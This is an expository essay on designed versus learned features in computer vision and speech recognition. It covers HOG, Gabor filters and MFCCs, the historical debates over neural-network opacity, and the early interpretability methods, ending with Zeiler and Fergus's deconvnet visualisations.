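# Hand-designed features, learned features and the interpretability of neural networks in vision and speech

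## Designed features, learned features and three senses of understanding

Computer vision tries to get machines to recognize what a picture shows, and automatic speech recognition tries to get them to recognize which words a person spoke. In both fields the raw input is a long list of numbers, either the brightness of every pixel or the air pressure at a microphone, measured thousands of times a second. These numbers are a poor basis for recognition. If a pedestrian takes one step to the left, or a cloud covers the sun, nearly every pixel value changes, though the picture still shows the same pedestrian. Systems in both fields therefore first use the raw numbers to compute other quantities, called features, which ideally change little while the object or the word stays the same. Later stages base their decisions on these features.

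Until about 2012, people mostly wrote the formulas for features by hand. Since then, the formulas have mostly come from training. An engineer sets up a neural network, a program with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers until the program gives the right answers on a collection of examples. Accuracy rose a great deal, but the change also drew the opacity objection, that a neural network may work but does not let people understand how or why. A research field called interpretability has since developed to explain what trained networks compute, and researchers have repeatedly found that some of the networks' features closely resemble ones that engineers had already designed. Whether that resemblance answers the objection or strengthens it depends on what the features are, how each kind comes about, and what the objectors wanted to understand.

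### Fixed features, trained classifier

In older systems, a fixed procedure turned the input into features, and a classifier, a decision rule with adjustable numbers, turned the features into an answer. Only the classifier learned from data.

*Temporal processing for feature extraction in speech recognition* (Černocký, 2002) describes the standard speech system of the time as three blocks. The first cut the recording into short frames and computed a handful of features for each. The second, usually a hidden Markov model (a statistical model of how sounds follow one another), calculated which speech sounds or words could have produced those features, and with what probability. The third, a language model, picked the candidate that made the most likely sentence. Engineers trained the second and third blocks on large collections of recordings and text, but feature extraction was "generally based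 on knowledge and beliefs". Černocký complained that most people treated it as given and neglected it.

Object detection in photographs followed the same plan, without the language model.

### HOG, from pixels to 3,780 numbers

*Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (Dalal and Triggs, 2005) introduced the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), the best-known designed feature for finding people in photographs. HOG records where the edges are and which way they run, because the outline of head, shoulders and legs varies much less than colours and brightness, which change with clothing and weather. *Human detection using histogram of oriented gradients* (Ramalingam) works through the calculation for a window 64 pixels wide and 128 high.

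HOG first computes the gradient at each pixel. It subtracts the brightness of the left neighbour from that of the right neighbour to get a horizontal difference Iₓ, and does the same with the neighbours above and below to get a vertical difference I_y. The strength of the gradient is √(Iₓ² + I_y²) and its direction is arctan(I_y / Iₓ). For example, if a pixel has brightness 0.2 on its left, 0.8 on its right and 0.5 both above and below, its gradient has strength 0.6 and direction 0 degrees. Brightness increases from left to right, so a vertical edge runs through that spot. Programmers often blur an image first to suppress noise, but HOG omits the blur because Dalal and Triggs found in their experiments that fine-scale gradients worked better.

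The program then divides the window into cells of 8 by 8 pixels, 8 cells across and 16 down. For each cell, it builds a histogram of gradient directions with nine bins, each 20 degrees wide, covering 0 to 180 degrees. Each pixel adds its gradient's strength to the bin for its direction. If the direction falls between the centres of two bins, the program splits the strength between them, so a gradient at 25 degrees adds three quarters of its strength to the bin centred on 30 and one quarter to the bin centred on 10. The resulting nine numbers don't record exactly where in the cell an edge lay, so the feature tolerates small shifts.

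Strong sunlight makes all gradients large and shade makes them all small, so the last step removes the overall contrast. The program groups cells into blocks of 2 by 2, strings the four histograms together into a list v of 36 numbers, and divides the list by its own length:

v → v / √(‖v‖² + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero in a blank patch. Blocks overlap, each one starting a single cell further along than the last, so there are 7 positions across and 15 down. The total is 7 × 15 × 36 = 3,780 numbers. The cells themselves hold only 8 × 16 × 9 = 1,152; the rest is repetition, since a cell in the interior belongs to four blocks and enters the list four times, scaled each time against different neighbours.

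The classifier is a linear support vector machine, one of the simplest kinds. It multiplies each of the 3,780 numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and reports a person if the sum exceeds a threshold. Training sets the weights using examples of windows with and without people. To search a whole photograph, the program slides the window along one cell at a time, then shrinks the photograph and repeats the search to find people nearer to the camera. It keeps only the highest-scoring window in each overlapping group. Ramalingam points out that the most important cells lie along the contours of the head, shoulders and feet.

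SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform that David Lowe published in 1999, also builds histograms of gradient directions, but only around distinctive points that the program first locates. It measures the directions relative to the dominant one at each point, so rotating the image has little effect on the result.

### The Gabor filter

HOG's subtraction of left neighbour from right is a tiny example of a filter, a grid or strip of weights that a program slides over an image or a sound and that gives a large output where the input matches it. The weights in this case are −1, 0, 1. A Gabor filter is a larger and more selective one, a patch of stripes that fades out towards its rim:

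g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx′/λ + ψ)

with x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ.

Here x and y are positions on the grid, measured from its centre, and x′ and y′ are the same positions after a rotation by the angle θ. The cosine produces the stripes and the exponential is the bell-shaped window. There are five parameters:

- λ, the wavelength, is the distance from one bright stripe to the next, and so fixes the width of the lines to which the filter responds.
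- θ, the orientation, is the direction across the stripes. At θ = 0 the stripes stand upright.
- ψ, the phase, slides the stripes under the window. At 0 degrees a bright stripe sits in the middle between two dark ones, and the filter responds to a thin bright line; at 90 degrees one side of the centre is bright and the other dark, and it responds to an edge.
- σ is the width of the window, which together with λ determines how many stripes are visible.
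- γ, the aspect ratio, stretches the window. Below 1, the patch is longer along the stripes than across them.

Engineers usually applied a bank of these filters with several orientations and wavelengths, for tasks such as telling textures apart or recognising irises and fingerprints. Their form also matches findings from biology. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats and found that many fired for an edge or bar of one orientation and hardly at all for others. In 1987 Judson Jones and Larry Palmer showed that Gabor functions fit the response profiles of such cells well.

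### Mel filterbanks and MFCCs

Speech researchers took their inspiration from the ear. Listeners hear the step from 200 to 300 Hz as a large change in pitch and the step from 5,000 to 5,100 Hz as a very small one. The mel scale, which goes back to experiments of the 1930s in which listeners judged distances between pitches, stretches the frequency axis to match. *Choice of Mel Filter Bank in Computing MFCC of a Resampled Speech* (2014) gives the usual formula, for a frequency f in hertz:

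mel = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700)

Some textbooks write the formula as 1127 · ln(1 + f/700), which gives the same curve with a different logarithm. A tone of 1,000 Hz is about 1,000 mel, 4,000 Hz is about 2,146 and 8,000 Hz is about 2,840. The lowest eighth of the range up to 8,000 Hz therefore takes up 35 percent of the mel scale, while the upper half takes up only 24 percent.

A mel filterbank puts this into practice with filters that are triangular on the frequency axis. Each filter adds up the energy in its band, giving most weight to the centre and less towards the sides. The centres are equally spaced in mel, so they get further apart in hertz as frequency rises. With 23 filters between 0 and 8,000 Hz, the two lowest centres are about 86 Hz apart and the two highest about 780 Hz. The filterbank therefore represents high frequencies at a lower resolution. Two sounds that differ only in fine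 detail at 7,000 Hz give nearly the same output, and no later stage can recover the difference.

*Feature extraction*, a manual page for the open-source speech recognition toolkit Kaldi, lists the full calculation with typical settings. The program cuts the recording into 25-millisecond frames, short enough that speech changes little within each one, and starts a new frame every 10 milliseconds. It then boosts the high frequencies, which are weak in voiced speech, by subtracting 97% of the previous sample from each sample. Černocký writes this rule as y(n) = x(n) − 0.97·x(n−1). The program fades out the ends of each frame so that the cut does not add spurious frequencies. A Fourier transform gives the energy at each frequency, and the filterbank condenses this to 23 numbers. The program takes the logarithm of each number because perceived loudness grows roughly with the logarithm of energy.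 The results are called log-mel features, and placing them side by side, frame after frame, produces a picture of the sound called a mel spectrogram.

One more step turns them into MFCCs, mel-frequency cepstral coefficients. If X₁ to X_K are the log energies from K filters, the i-th coefficient is

cᵢ = Σₖ Xₖ · cos(i(k − ½)π/K)

and the program keeps only the first dozen or so. The reasoning comes from a model of the voice. The vocal cords produce a buzz, and the throat and mouth shape it. In the spectrum these two contributions multiply, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The shape of the mouth, which distinguishes one vowel from another, shows up as broad humps across the filters, while the pitch of the buzz shows up as fine ripples. Low values of i pick out the humps, so dropping the high ones throws most of the pitch away. Shimodaira and Bell (2021), in *Speech Signal Analysis*,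 add a more mundane reason. The older statistical models worked best when the features varied independently of one another, which neighbouring filter energies do not and cepstral coefficients more nearly do. Neural networks have no such need, and engineers who feed them usually stop at the log-mel stage.

The evidence that made MFCCs standard came from a small study. In *Comparison of Parametric Representations for Monosyllabic Word Recognition in Continuously Spoken Sentences*, Davis and Mermelstein (1980) compared five kinds of features on 52 easily confused one-syllable words from two male speakers, matching each speaker only against his own recordings. Ten MFCCs per frame, computed from 20 triangular filters, did best, with 96.5 percent of words right for one speaker and 95.0 percent for the other. Davis and Mermelstein suggested that the advantage may come from a better match to what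 the ear picks up, and warned that the ranking might not carry over to systems built differently. It has carried over rather well, since *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (2026) reports that state-of-the-art systems for transcribing speech, identifying speakers and detecting emotion have used mel spectrograms as input.

### Convolutional layers and how training sets them

A convolutional layer is a bank of filters whose weights nobody has chosen. The arithmetic is the same as for a Gabor filter. At each position (i, j) of the image x, the program multiplies the weights w by the pixels beneath them and adds everything up, together with a constant b:

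z(i, j) = b + Σ w(p, q) · x(i + p, j + q)

where the sum runs over all positions (p, q) in the grid. It then usually replaces negative results with zero. One filter, slid over the whole image, yields one map of outputs, which engineers call a channel, and a layer may contain dozens or hundreds. The next layer's filters slide over all of these maps at once, so their weights apply to the first layer's outputs and no longer to pixels. A third layer works on the outputs of the second, and so on, up to a final stage that gives a score for each possible answer. For sound, the grid can be a strip of weights that slides along the waveform.

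At the start the weights are random numbers and the scores are worthless. Training shows the network an image whose correct label is known and computes a loss L, a number that is large when the network's answer is wrong. Calculus gives, for every weight in every layer, the rate at which L would change if that weight changed slightly. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

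w → w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is the size of the step. The procedure repeats this over a great many examples. Nothing in it mentions edges, stripes or the ear. People choose the number and size of the filters, the examples and the loss; the weights follow from those choices. The layer could end up with HOG's −1, 0, 1 among its filters, or with a Gabor patch, and in the first layer of vision networks something very like a Gabor patch is a common outcome, for reasons that lie partly in the statistics of photographs.

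The line between designed and learned features was never quite sharp. The cosine transform in MFCCs is partly based on data, since Davis and Mermelstein cited a statistical analysis of Dutch vowels whose main patterns of variation closely resembled cosines. Černocký admitted that the usual theory gives no straightforward argument for applying the cosine transform after a mel filterbank. But when he derived a replacement from recorded speech, it was so close to the cosines that he took it as a sign that the original choice had not been wrong. In 2002, he also predicted that neural networks would become a standard part of feature extraction within a decade. In vision, the shift came about when he predicted, with a convolutional network winning the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012.

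### Three things a person may want to understand

"We do not understand how it works" can express at least three different complaints, and HOG supplies an example of what would satisfy each.

One sense of understanding a feature is knowing why it is there. Block normalisation in HOG is there because contrast varies with the lighting, whether or not a person is present, and dividing each block's feature vector by its length removes that variation. Dalal and Triggs supported this explanation by varying each stage of the calculation and measuring the effect on detection. They found that good local normalisation was among the things that mattered.

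Another sense of understanding is readable content, which means being able to say what a feature responds to. Each of HOG's 3,780 numbers has a plain description, such as "the amount of near-vertical edge in the third cell of the fifth row, relative to its neighbours". A person can draw them all as short strokes on a grid and see the outline of a pedestrian. Because the classifier only computes a weighted sum of these numbers, its weights can be drawn on the same grid.

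The third sense is being able to predict how a system will behave, especially when it will fail. HOG's orientation bins run from 0 to 180 degrees, so they ignore which side of an edge is brighter. We can therefore predict, without any experiment, that a dark coat against a pale wall and a pale coat against a dark wall will give much the same features. We can also predict that a HOG detector trained on upright people will probably miss someone lying on the pavement, since the edges land in the wrong bins.

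Designed features regularly met one of these demands and failed another. HOG does less well on prediction than the coat example suggests, because an engineer cannot tell from the formula which lamp posts and tree trunks the detector will mistake for people. Ramalingam recommends raising the detection threshold from its natural value of 0 to about 0.4 to avoid false alarms, a value that appears to come from trial and error. The purpose of a setting can also be unclear. In a table of settings by Dalal that Ramalingam reproduces, the detectors for cows and sheep use 18 bins over the full 360 degrees, while the detector for horses uses 9 bins over 180, and it is hard to think of an anatomical reason for the difference.

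The purpose of MFCCs is well argued, but the individual coefficients are hard to interpret. The first roughly compares the energy in low and high frequencies, but few people could say what a change in the seventh sounds like. In *On the Decorrelation of Filter-Bank Energies in Speech Recognition*, Nadeu, Hernando and Gorricho listed "poor physical meaning" among the disadvantages of cepstral coefficients and proposed replacing them with a simpler filtering of the log energies.

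Designers may also be wrong about why a feature works. In *A Comparison of PLP-RPS and PLP-IMELDA Acoustic Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Richardson and Hunt examined a successful feature that its designers had modelled on human hearing. Their experiments suggested that it worked because it happened to approximate a useful statistical property, rather than because it modelled hearing. A rival feature, computed from data, had that property exactly. The mel scale is open to a similar doubt. Donald Greenwood, who had worked on the mel experiments in the 1950s, wrote in 2009 that the scale appeared to be biased and asked why anyone still used it. *Exploring spectro-temporal features in end-to-end convolutional neural networks* (2019) gives a separate argument for a similar scale. People with shorter vocal tracts produce the same speech patterns at proportionally higher frequencies.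 On a logarithmic axis this stretch becomes a shift, so a system need not learn every pattern again for each size of speaker. That would be a good reason to space the filters this way even if the data on human pitch judgements were worthless. Černocký raised the general concern that findings about hearing often describe the ear's limitations, and said that nobody knew whether copying a limitation helps a machine.

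With learned features, too, a person can have one sense of understanding without the others. A first-layer filter whose weights form a striped patch is easy to read, but no one put it there for a reason, and the stripes give little clue to which photographs the whole network will get wrong. An engineer who has tested a network on thousands of hours of noisy telephone calls may predict its error rate on the next thousand hours quite well without being able to describe any of its features.

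## What established vision and speech researchers asked for

Even before neural networks succeeded, people complained that a recogniser could work without teaching anyone anything. Speech researchers heard this complaint in the 1960s about hand-built systems and again in the 1990s about statistical models. Vision researchers raised it around 2012, when neural networks began to beat their methods, and by 2017 people in image processing and machine learning were raising it too. The critics did not all want the same thing, and several had built their careers on the older methods.

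### Speech before deep networks

In 1969 John Pierce, a senior manager at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a letter advising speech recognition researchers to give up. He thought people follow speech more by guessing from the sense of the conversation than by hearing each sound, so a general voice typewriter would need a native speaker's intelligence and command of English. He also rejected the argument that building recognisers at least teaches us something about speech. In his view, most of the builders behaved like "mad inventors" or "untrustworthy engineers", and the results of their experiments were often obscure.

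John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence whose Stanford laboratory worked on speech, drafted a reply to Pierce. He wrote that most of these researchers were seriously learning about speech. He suspected that Pierce, who had already ended such work at Bell, was really writing for the people who fund research. Both men put accuracy at about 95 percent for small vocabularies and agreed that this was not good enough. McCarthy also conceded the point about obscure results, and urged researchers to plan experiments that would teach them more than whether a method worked. The recognisers in dispute were mostly hand-built, so designing a system by hand was not enough to satisfy a critic who wanted to learn something from it.

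*Should recognizers have ears?* (Hermansky, 1998) recounts that the designers of early speech recognition systems hoped to understand every source of variation in speech, but that their hand-crafted systems mostly worked only under tightly controlled conditions. In the early 1980s hidden Markov models became the dominant approach. Some in the field called them "ignorance-based" because they start with little built-in knowledge and learn the rest from recordings. Hermansky thought their success was justified, because what people knew about speech was incomplete and sometimes "outright wrong", so building it in gave worse results than learning from the data.

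He objected that the knowledge inside a trained model was "not always transparent" and that nobody had good techniques for reusing it. Models performed poorly on new kinds of problem, so each new application needed new training data. Engineers also adjusted the model's structure and probabilities by hand until the scores improved, which reminded him of the hand-crafted systems the models had replaced. He wanted researchers to spend more time interpreting their results, and to report failed attempts and why they failed.

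Much of this complaint about hidden Markov models could have been made about neural networks in 2017. Of the three senses of understanding, Hermansky most needed known purpose, because an engineer who knows why a feature helps can carry it over to the next task instead of learning it again from data. He gave a rough calculation of the potential gain. By some estimates, a speech signal carries about 40,000 bits per second, while the words in it, written down, amount to fewer than 60. A recogniser therefore has to discard nearly everything, and human hearing offers a guide to what can go. Hermansky had a stake in this argument, having designed a well-known feature modelled on hearing. But he also warned against blindly copying facts about the ear, and he wanted engineers to tune such knowledge on recorded speech, or even derive it from recordings.

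In *Speculations on knowledge versus data in ASR*, Hermansky (1997) discussed a remark by the speech researcher Chin-Hui Lee that "robust speech recognition cannot be solved simply by collecting more data". Lee later proposed building recognisers from detectors of phonetic attributes, such as voicing or nasality, whose outputs a phonetician could check. His remark has held up poorly as a forecast about accuracy, since recognisers became robust largely because engineers trained bigger networks on far more speech. Hermansky's wish for knowledge from a system that remains useful after that system is replaced does not depend on Lee's forecast.

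### Insight or accuracy in vision

In vision, the most cited source is one sentence in the prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton), the paper on AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012. According to the prologue, the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. LeCun, then at New York University, had developed convolutional networks in the late 1980s.

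According to the prologue, most vision researchers also believed that a vision system had to be carefully designed by hand, based on a detailed understanding of the task. They assumed that a network that learned only from images and the names of the objects in them would never solve the problem. Researchers could answer this objection with a good score, but not the separate objection that networks give no insight even if they work.

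The rejected paper helps to tell them apart. The prologue does not name it, but LeCun's workshop slides, *Scene Understanding With Deep Learning* (2013), list a paper by Clément Farabet and others as "rejected from CVPR 2012", the conference in question. That paper is almost certainly *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers* (Farabet, Couprie and colleagues, 2012), which describes a method for labelling every pixel of a photograph with the kind of object it belongs to, such as road, building or cloud.

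Their program makes copies of the photograph at several scales and runs the same small convolutional network over each copy, so that every pixel receives a list of learned features describing both its close surroundings and the wider scene. Separately, the program merges neighbouring pixels of similar colour into segments, and those segments into larger ones, until it has a tree. A classifier then estimates what share dₐ of each segment belongs to each category a, and the program calculates the segment's impurity:

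S = −Σₐ dₐ ln dₐ

A segment that is all road scores 0, and one that is half road and half building scores about 0.69. Each pixel takes its label from the purest segment that contains it.

Farabet and colleagues reported record accuracy on three standard collections of photographs, with 8, 33 and 170 categories, and their program was about ten times faster than its competitors. So if the prologue is right about the reasons for rejection, the reviewers wanted something besides accuracy. It is also odd that they found no insight in the system, because Farabet and colleagues had deliberately chosen the tree, the purity rule and the sharing of weights across scales, and gave reasons for each. Training produced the features and the classifier.

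A letter to the conference's programme chair, written closer to the event, circulated online in 2012, and readers generally attribute it to LeCun. The writer withdraws the paper, although LeCun's slides list it as rejected, and complains that the reviewers counted its lack of hand-designed features against it. In 2013, LeCun gave a less flattering explanation for such reactions, writing that feature engineering was the "bread-and-butter" of much of the vision community and that this created resistance to learning features. The resistance was not uniform, since LeCun's slides also list a 2013 version of the work in a journal that vision researchers regard as one of their best.

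The ImageNet result settled the question of accuracy for most people. The contest used about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories and counted an answer as wrong if the correct category was not among a system's five best guesses. Krizhevsky and colleagues' entry had an error rate of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the second-best entry. Their network had 60 million adjustable numbers and took five to six days to train on two graphics processors. The prologue says the network "almost halved" the error rate, but the actual reduction was 42 percent, which was still far more than anyone was used to.

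Jitendra Malik of the University of California, Berkeley, was one of the sceptics, and his recollection differs from the prologue's account. He and his colleagues doubted that networks could compete with hand-designed features. Networks had done well on collections of handwritten digits, but vision researchers considered these toys. Malik told Geoffrey Hinton, who led the AlexNet group, that convincing the field would take results on the real-world photographs it used, and Hinton produced them. Malik remembers that the doubts at the workshop where the group presented its results were again about performance. People wondered whether the success would extend from naming a whole picture to finding the objects in it, whether other groups could repeat it, and whether the training procedure would reliably find good weights. Within two years researchers had adapted the network to object detection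 and beaten the previous methods. No one had proved that the training procedure was reliable, but Malik was content to leave that to theorists while experimenters continued their work.

Another witness remembers the same workshop as a clash over understanding. *La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of neural networks by three French social scientists, quotes an anonymous vision researcher interviewed in March 2018. He said his colleagues held that you must be able to explain why you build each part of a system the way you do, and that well-thought-out features let you say that you know exactly why everything is there. This is the demand for known purpose, almost in those words. Then someone arrived with a "big black box" of 100 million parameters (his figure) and beat them all. He also thought the result ruined ten years of clever tuning, so it is hard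 to tell from his account how much of the objection was principle and how much was pride.

He recalls that someone in the audience asked whether the network's answer would stay the same if the image moved. Alex Krizhevsky, the student who had built the network, did not understand the question, and LeCun answered it from the back of the room. LeCun could answer it from the network's architecture, which people had designed. The network applies the same filter at every position, and a later step, called pooling, keeps only the largest output in each small neighbourhood, so a small shift changes little. HOG's histograms tolerate small shifts for a similar reason.

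In his 2013 slides, LeCun argued that the standard vision systems of 2006 to 2012 were not very different from convolutional networks. In those systems, SIFT filters an image for oriented edges, keeps the strongest response at each point and adds the responses up into histograms. A second stage matches the results against a list of typical patterns and pools them again, and a classifier makes the decision. A convolutional network also alternates between filtering and pooling. If LeCun is right, vision researchers could have known the purpose of every stage of the network, much as they did for their own systems, but not the purpose of each individual filter, because nobody had chosen the weights.

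Alan Yuille, an established vision researcher at Johns Hopkins University, kept asking for understanding after deep networks became accurate. In *Deep Nets*, Yuille and Liu (2018) write that the field was "fairly skeptical" until AlexNet's impressive performance, which fits Malik's account. Researchers who inspected trained networks had found units that roughly correspond to objects or their parts, but Yuille and Liu call these studies "fairly impressionistic". They suggest that true understanding would let researchers do something new, such as build models of objects and their parts without labelled examples.

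They had already accepted that networks were the most accurate tool available, but they also wanted to predict when a network would fail. In one example from Yuille and Liu, researchers used computer graphics to show a sofa to a standard object detector from different angles. The detector's score on a common accuracy measure, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 depending on the viewpoint. Yuille and Liu suspected that the training photographs had favoured some viewpoints over others. They also pointed out that collections for training self-driving cars almost never include a baby sitting in the road, so a good average score is little evidence of how a network would handle such a case.

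### Understanding images rather than networks

Image processing, which includes sharpening photographs and removing noise from them, went through the same change a little later. Michael Elad was a professor at the Technion in Israel and editor-in-chief of a leading journal on the mathematics of imaging. In *Deep, Deep Trouble* (2017), he described his colleagues' attitude to deep learning as a mixture of "disgust and envy".

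Elad's main example was noise removal, to which researchers had devoted thousands of papers and a good deal of advanced mathematics. In 2012 Harold Burger, Christian Schuler and Stefan Harmeling added artificial noise to a large set of clean images and trained a network to recover the originals. After much tedious adjustment, the network outperformed every known algorithm. Elad thought that a company with noisy photographs should be delighted. But effective noise removal had been only a small part of the scientists' aim. They wanted to understand the images themselves.

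A denoising method from Elad's own speciality illustrates what he had in mind. It assumes that every small patch of a clean photograph is the sum of a few patterns from a fixed dictionary. Random noise does not have this structure, so approximating a noisy patch with only a few patterns removes most of the noise. If the method works well, that is evidence that photographs have this structure, and the finding can be useful for other tasks. A trained network may exploit the same structure or a better one, but researchers cannot tell which from its high score alone.

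Examining how the network works would therefore satisfy Elad only if it revealed something about photographs, whereas the worry in the sofa example is about how the system will behave. Elad also wrote that he could not dismiss the elegance of some work with networks, such as programs that repaint a photograph in the style of a given painting, a task that nobody had known how to formulate a few years before.

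Elad was open about his stake in the outcome. In a summary of a 2019 panel discussion, he called deep learning "dark magic" and predicted a massive comeback for classical image processing once networks stopped improving. In *Design of Deep Learning Architectures* (February 2020), he mocked the usual way of choosing a network's layout as "Pile and Guess" and proposed deriving the layout from classical algorithms instead. Of the five benefits he listed, the fourth was that such networks may bring better understanding and explainability, and the fifth was "a good feeling that our past work has not been in vain".

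Elad's claims could be true even if, as that last line might suggest, the demand for explanation is a way of protecting old expertise. Anyone can test the first benefit he claims, that such networks can be much smaller and just as effective. His group's networks performed nearly as well as a standard one with roughly a tenth as many adjustable numbers, though he admitted that the approach had not yet broken any performance barrier. His claim about explainability is weaker, since the talk offers no test of whether anyone understands these networks better.

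Other critics objected mainly to how people worked with the networks. *Deep Learning*, an undated statement on a vision researcher's page at McGill University, describes a routine in which researchers take a trained network, tweak it, press a button, record the benchmark score and write a paper. It asks why the field has "abandoned good old fashioned science" and says that few people care to analyse the resulting hacks. Pierce had made a similar criticism of speech recognition in 1969.

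### Alchemy and the steam engine

The sharpest public exchange took place within machine learning. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted the Test of Time award at NIPS, the field's main conference, for his work with Benjamin Recht. He said in his acceptance talk that "Machine learning has become alchemy". Within days, the technology news site Synced (2017) reported LeCun's rebuttal.

A few days after Rahimi's remarks, Recht (2017) clarified in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that the two of them mainly wanted better experiments, of the kind a physicist runs to explain a puzzling effect. Many listeners had thought Rahimi was asking for more theorems. Too often, researchers took "experiment" to mean trying things until a benchmark score rose. One puzzle was batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside a network during training. It works extremely well, but Rahimi and Recht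 said that nobody understood why. They also argued that engineers adjust a network's design until the usual training procedure can handle it. A faster procedure that fits the training examples better may then do worse on new ones, because nobody has adjusted the design to suit it.

The addendum also shows how hard it can be to tell real instability from a software bug. Rahimi had presented a case in which training collapsed after a small change in how the computer rounded numbers. A colleague found that the change had turned a setting of 0.999 into exactly 1, which made the program divide by zero. Recht withdrew that example as an ordinary bug but maintained that two others showed real instability.

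LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the alchemy comparison insulting and wrong. He agreed that understanding is good, but argued that historically the working device has almost always come before the theory. People had telescopes before a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He wrote that criticising engineers for this is like criticising James Watt for not being Carnot, the physicist who later worked out the limits of steam engines. He also thought the demand for theory first had already done damage, because it led researchers to drop neural networks for more than ten years despite plenty of evidence that they worked. By his account, networks came with no guarantee that training would find a good solution, so researchers favoured methods they could prove theorems about.

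Tom Mitchell, who wrote a standard textbook on machine learning and is outside LeCun's camp, gives this some support. He recalled in an interview with LeCun that speakers in the 1990s took care to call their probabilistic methods "principled". In *Machine Learning*, he understood the word as a dig at people who merely followed gradients, as neural network researchers do. A preference for provable methods may have delayed neural networks, but so did a shortage of data and computing power, and LeCun's reply does not distinguish between the two causes.

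LeCun's historical argument works against anyone who would forbid a method until a theory exists, but Rahimi and Recht had not asked for that. Recht wrote that they did not want the field to slow down, only to put more effort into justification. LeCun's examples are also all cases in which a theory was eventually found, and they don't show how long a theory of neural networks might take. One of them, the aeroplane, partly supports Rahimi and Recht. The Wright brothers had no complete theory of flight, but they tested about 200 wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel before they flew under power, which is the kind of simple experiment Rahimi and Recht had in mind. LeCun himself wanted understanding as well as a working machine. In slides from July 2013, he had shown an early French aeroplane and asked what the equivalent of aerodynamics would be for understanding intelligence (LeCun, 2013).

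### How far to trust these accounts

Most of this testimony was given several years after the events. The prologue appeared five years after the rejection it describes, and the people who wrote it had won the argument. They do not quote the reviews, which would be much better evidence of what the reviewers wanted. The French interviewee puts the network's error rate at 17 percent and its rivals' at a little over 27, but the official figures are 15.3 and 26.2. He may have mixed up two results, since AlexNet's error rate on the 2010 test images was 17.0 percent. He has the size of the gap about right, which is some reason to believe the outline of his story, but the dialogue he reports from the workshop deserves more caution.

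Most of the sceptics who left accounts eventually accepted neural networks. Pascal Fua, who runs a vision laboratory in Lausanne, told CVPR Daily (2020) that 2012 had felt like a tsunami, and that LeCun and others had said it would sweep classical researchers away. "We were the dinosaurs," he said, but they adapted, and their knowledge of geometry remained useful. These documents contain no accounts from researchers who gave up on the field or from the reviewers of 2012.

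Vision researchers' actions are better evidence of their priorities than their later recollections. They took up networks within about two years of the ImageNet result, when nobody could explain the learned features to the standard that Yuille and Liu were still asking for in 2018. If understanding had been their main condition, they would have waited longer. But people can adopt a tool because their competitors have it and still think something is missing. Elad let deep learning into his research group but still insisted on a clear understanding of the ideas it developed. He wrote that time would tell whether he was aiming for the impossible.

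## How interpretability research on neural networks began

Researchers were trying to explain trained neural networks long before most vision researchers adopted them. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1995) wrote that what networks learn is "usually incomprehensible to humans". The objections of vision and speech researchers are therefore only one possible source of today's interpretability research. We can trace who influenced whom by looking at who did the early work, whose methods they borrowed and what reasons they gave.

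### Explanations for users

Craven and Shavlik's program, TREPAN, submits inputs to a network and, without examining its internals, builds a decision tree, a branching list of simple questions, that matches the network's answers as often as possible. Craven and Shavlik judged a tree partly by its fidelity, or how often it agrees with the network, and reported high-fidelity trees that people could still read. But a tree can give the same answers as a network while computing them differently, so it reveals more about the network's behaviour than about its features.

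*Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) calls this approach "pedagogical" and contrasts it with a "decompositional" one, which turns the weights of each unit into a rule. Suppose a unit has three yes-or-no inputs with weights 3, 3 and 1, and switches on when the weights of the inputs that are present add up to more than 5. It switches on only if the first two are both present, so the rule is "first and second". This works for small networks, but the number of combinations to check doubles with every extra input.

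The usual classification of rule-extraction methods comes from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle. Their *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995) cites work on medical diagnosis and on expert systems, programs that gave advice by applying rules written by specialists. Unlike a neural network, an expert system could list the rules behind its advice. Rule extraction therefore had a different background from the design of features for vision or speech.

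DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had a similar concern when it announced its Explainable AI programme in 2016. Over about four years, it paid around a dozen teams to build systems that could explain their decisions to users, such as intelligence analysts, without losing much accuracy. The teams also had to test the explanations on people.

Rule extraction and the DARPA programme both served people who must decide whether to accept a system's answer, and who mainly need its behaviour to be predictable. Someone designing a new vision system learns little from a decision tree that imitates an existing one.

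### Projecting activity back to pixels

Two papers from late 2013, about a year after the ImageNet result, are much more closely connected to computer vision. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wrote that there was still little insight into how these networks work, and that this was "deeply unsatisfactory" from a scientific standpoint. They argued that without such understanding, people could improve networks only by trial and error. According to the AlexNet prologue, the reviewers who rejected LeCun's paper had also complained of a lack of insight. Rob Fergus was a vision researcher who had worked on object recognition before deep networks became the standard method. He did his doctorate at Oxford with Andrew Zisserman, who co-wrote the other 2013 paper.

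Anyone can display the weights of a first-layer filter as a small picture, but the weights of later layers do not apply to pixels, so Zeiler and Fergus needed a way back to the image. They used a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs the layers in reverse:

1. Feed a photograph through the network. At every pooling step, record which position in each neighbourhood supplied the output.
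2. Choose one unit's response and set all the other outputs in its layer to zero.
3. Go back one layer by returning each value to its recorded position, replacing negative values with zero and applying the layer's own filters, flipped in both directions.
4. Repeat step 3 until the result is an image.

The result looks like a piece of the original photograph with only the structures that contributed to the response. Zeiler and Fergus did this for the nine photographs that activated each unit most strongly. In one case the nine patches seemed to have nothing in common, but the reconstructions showed that the unit was responding to the grass in the background.

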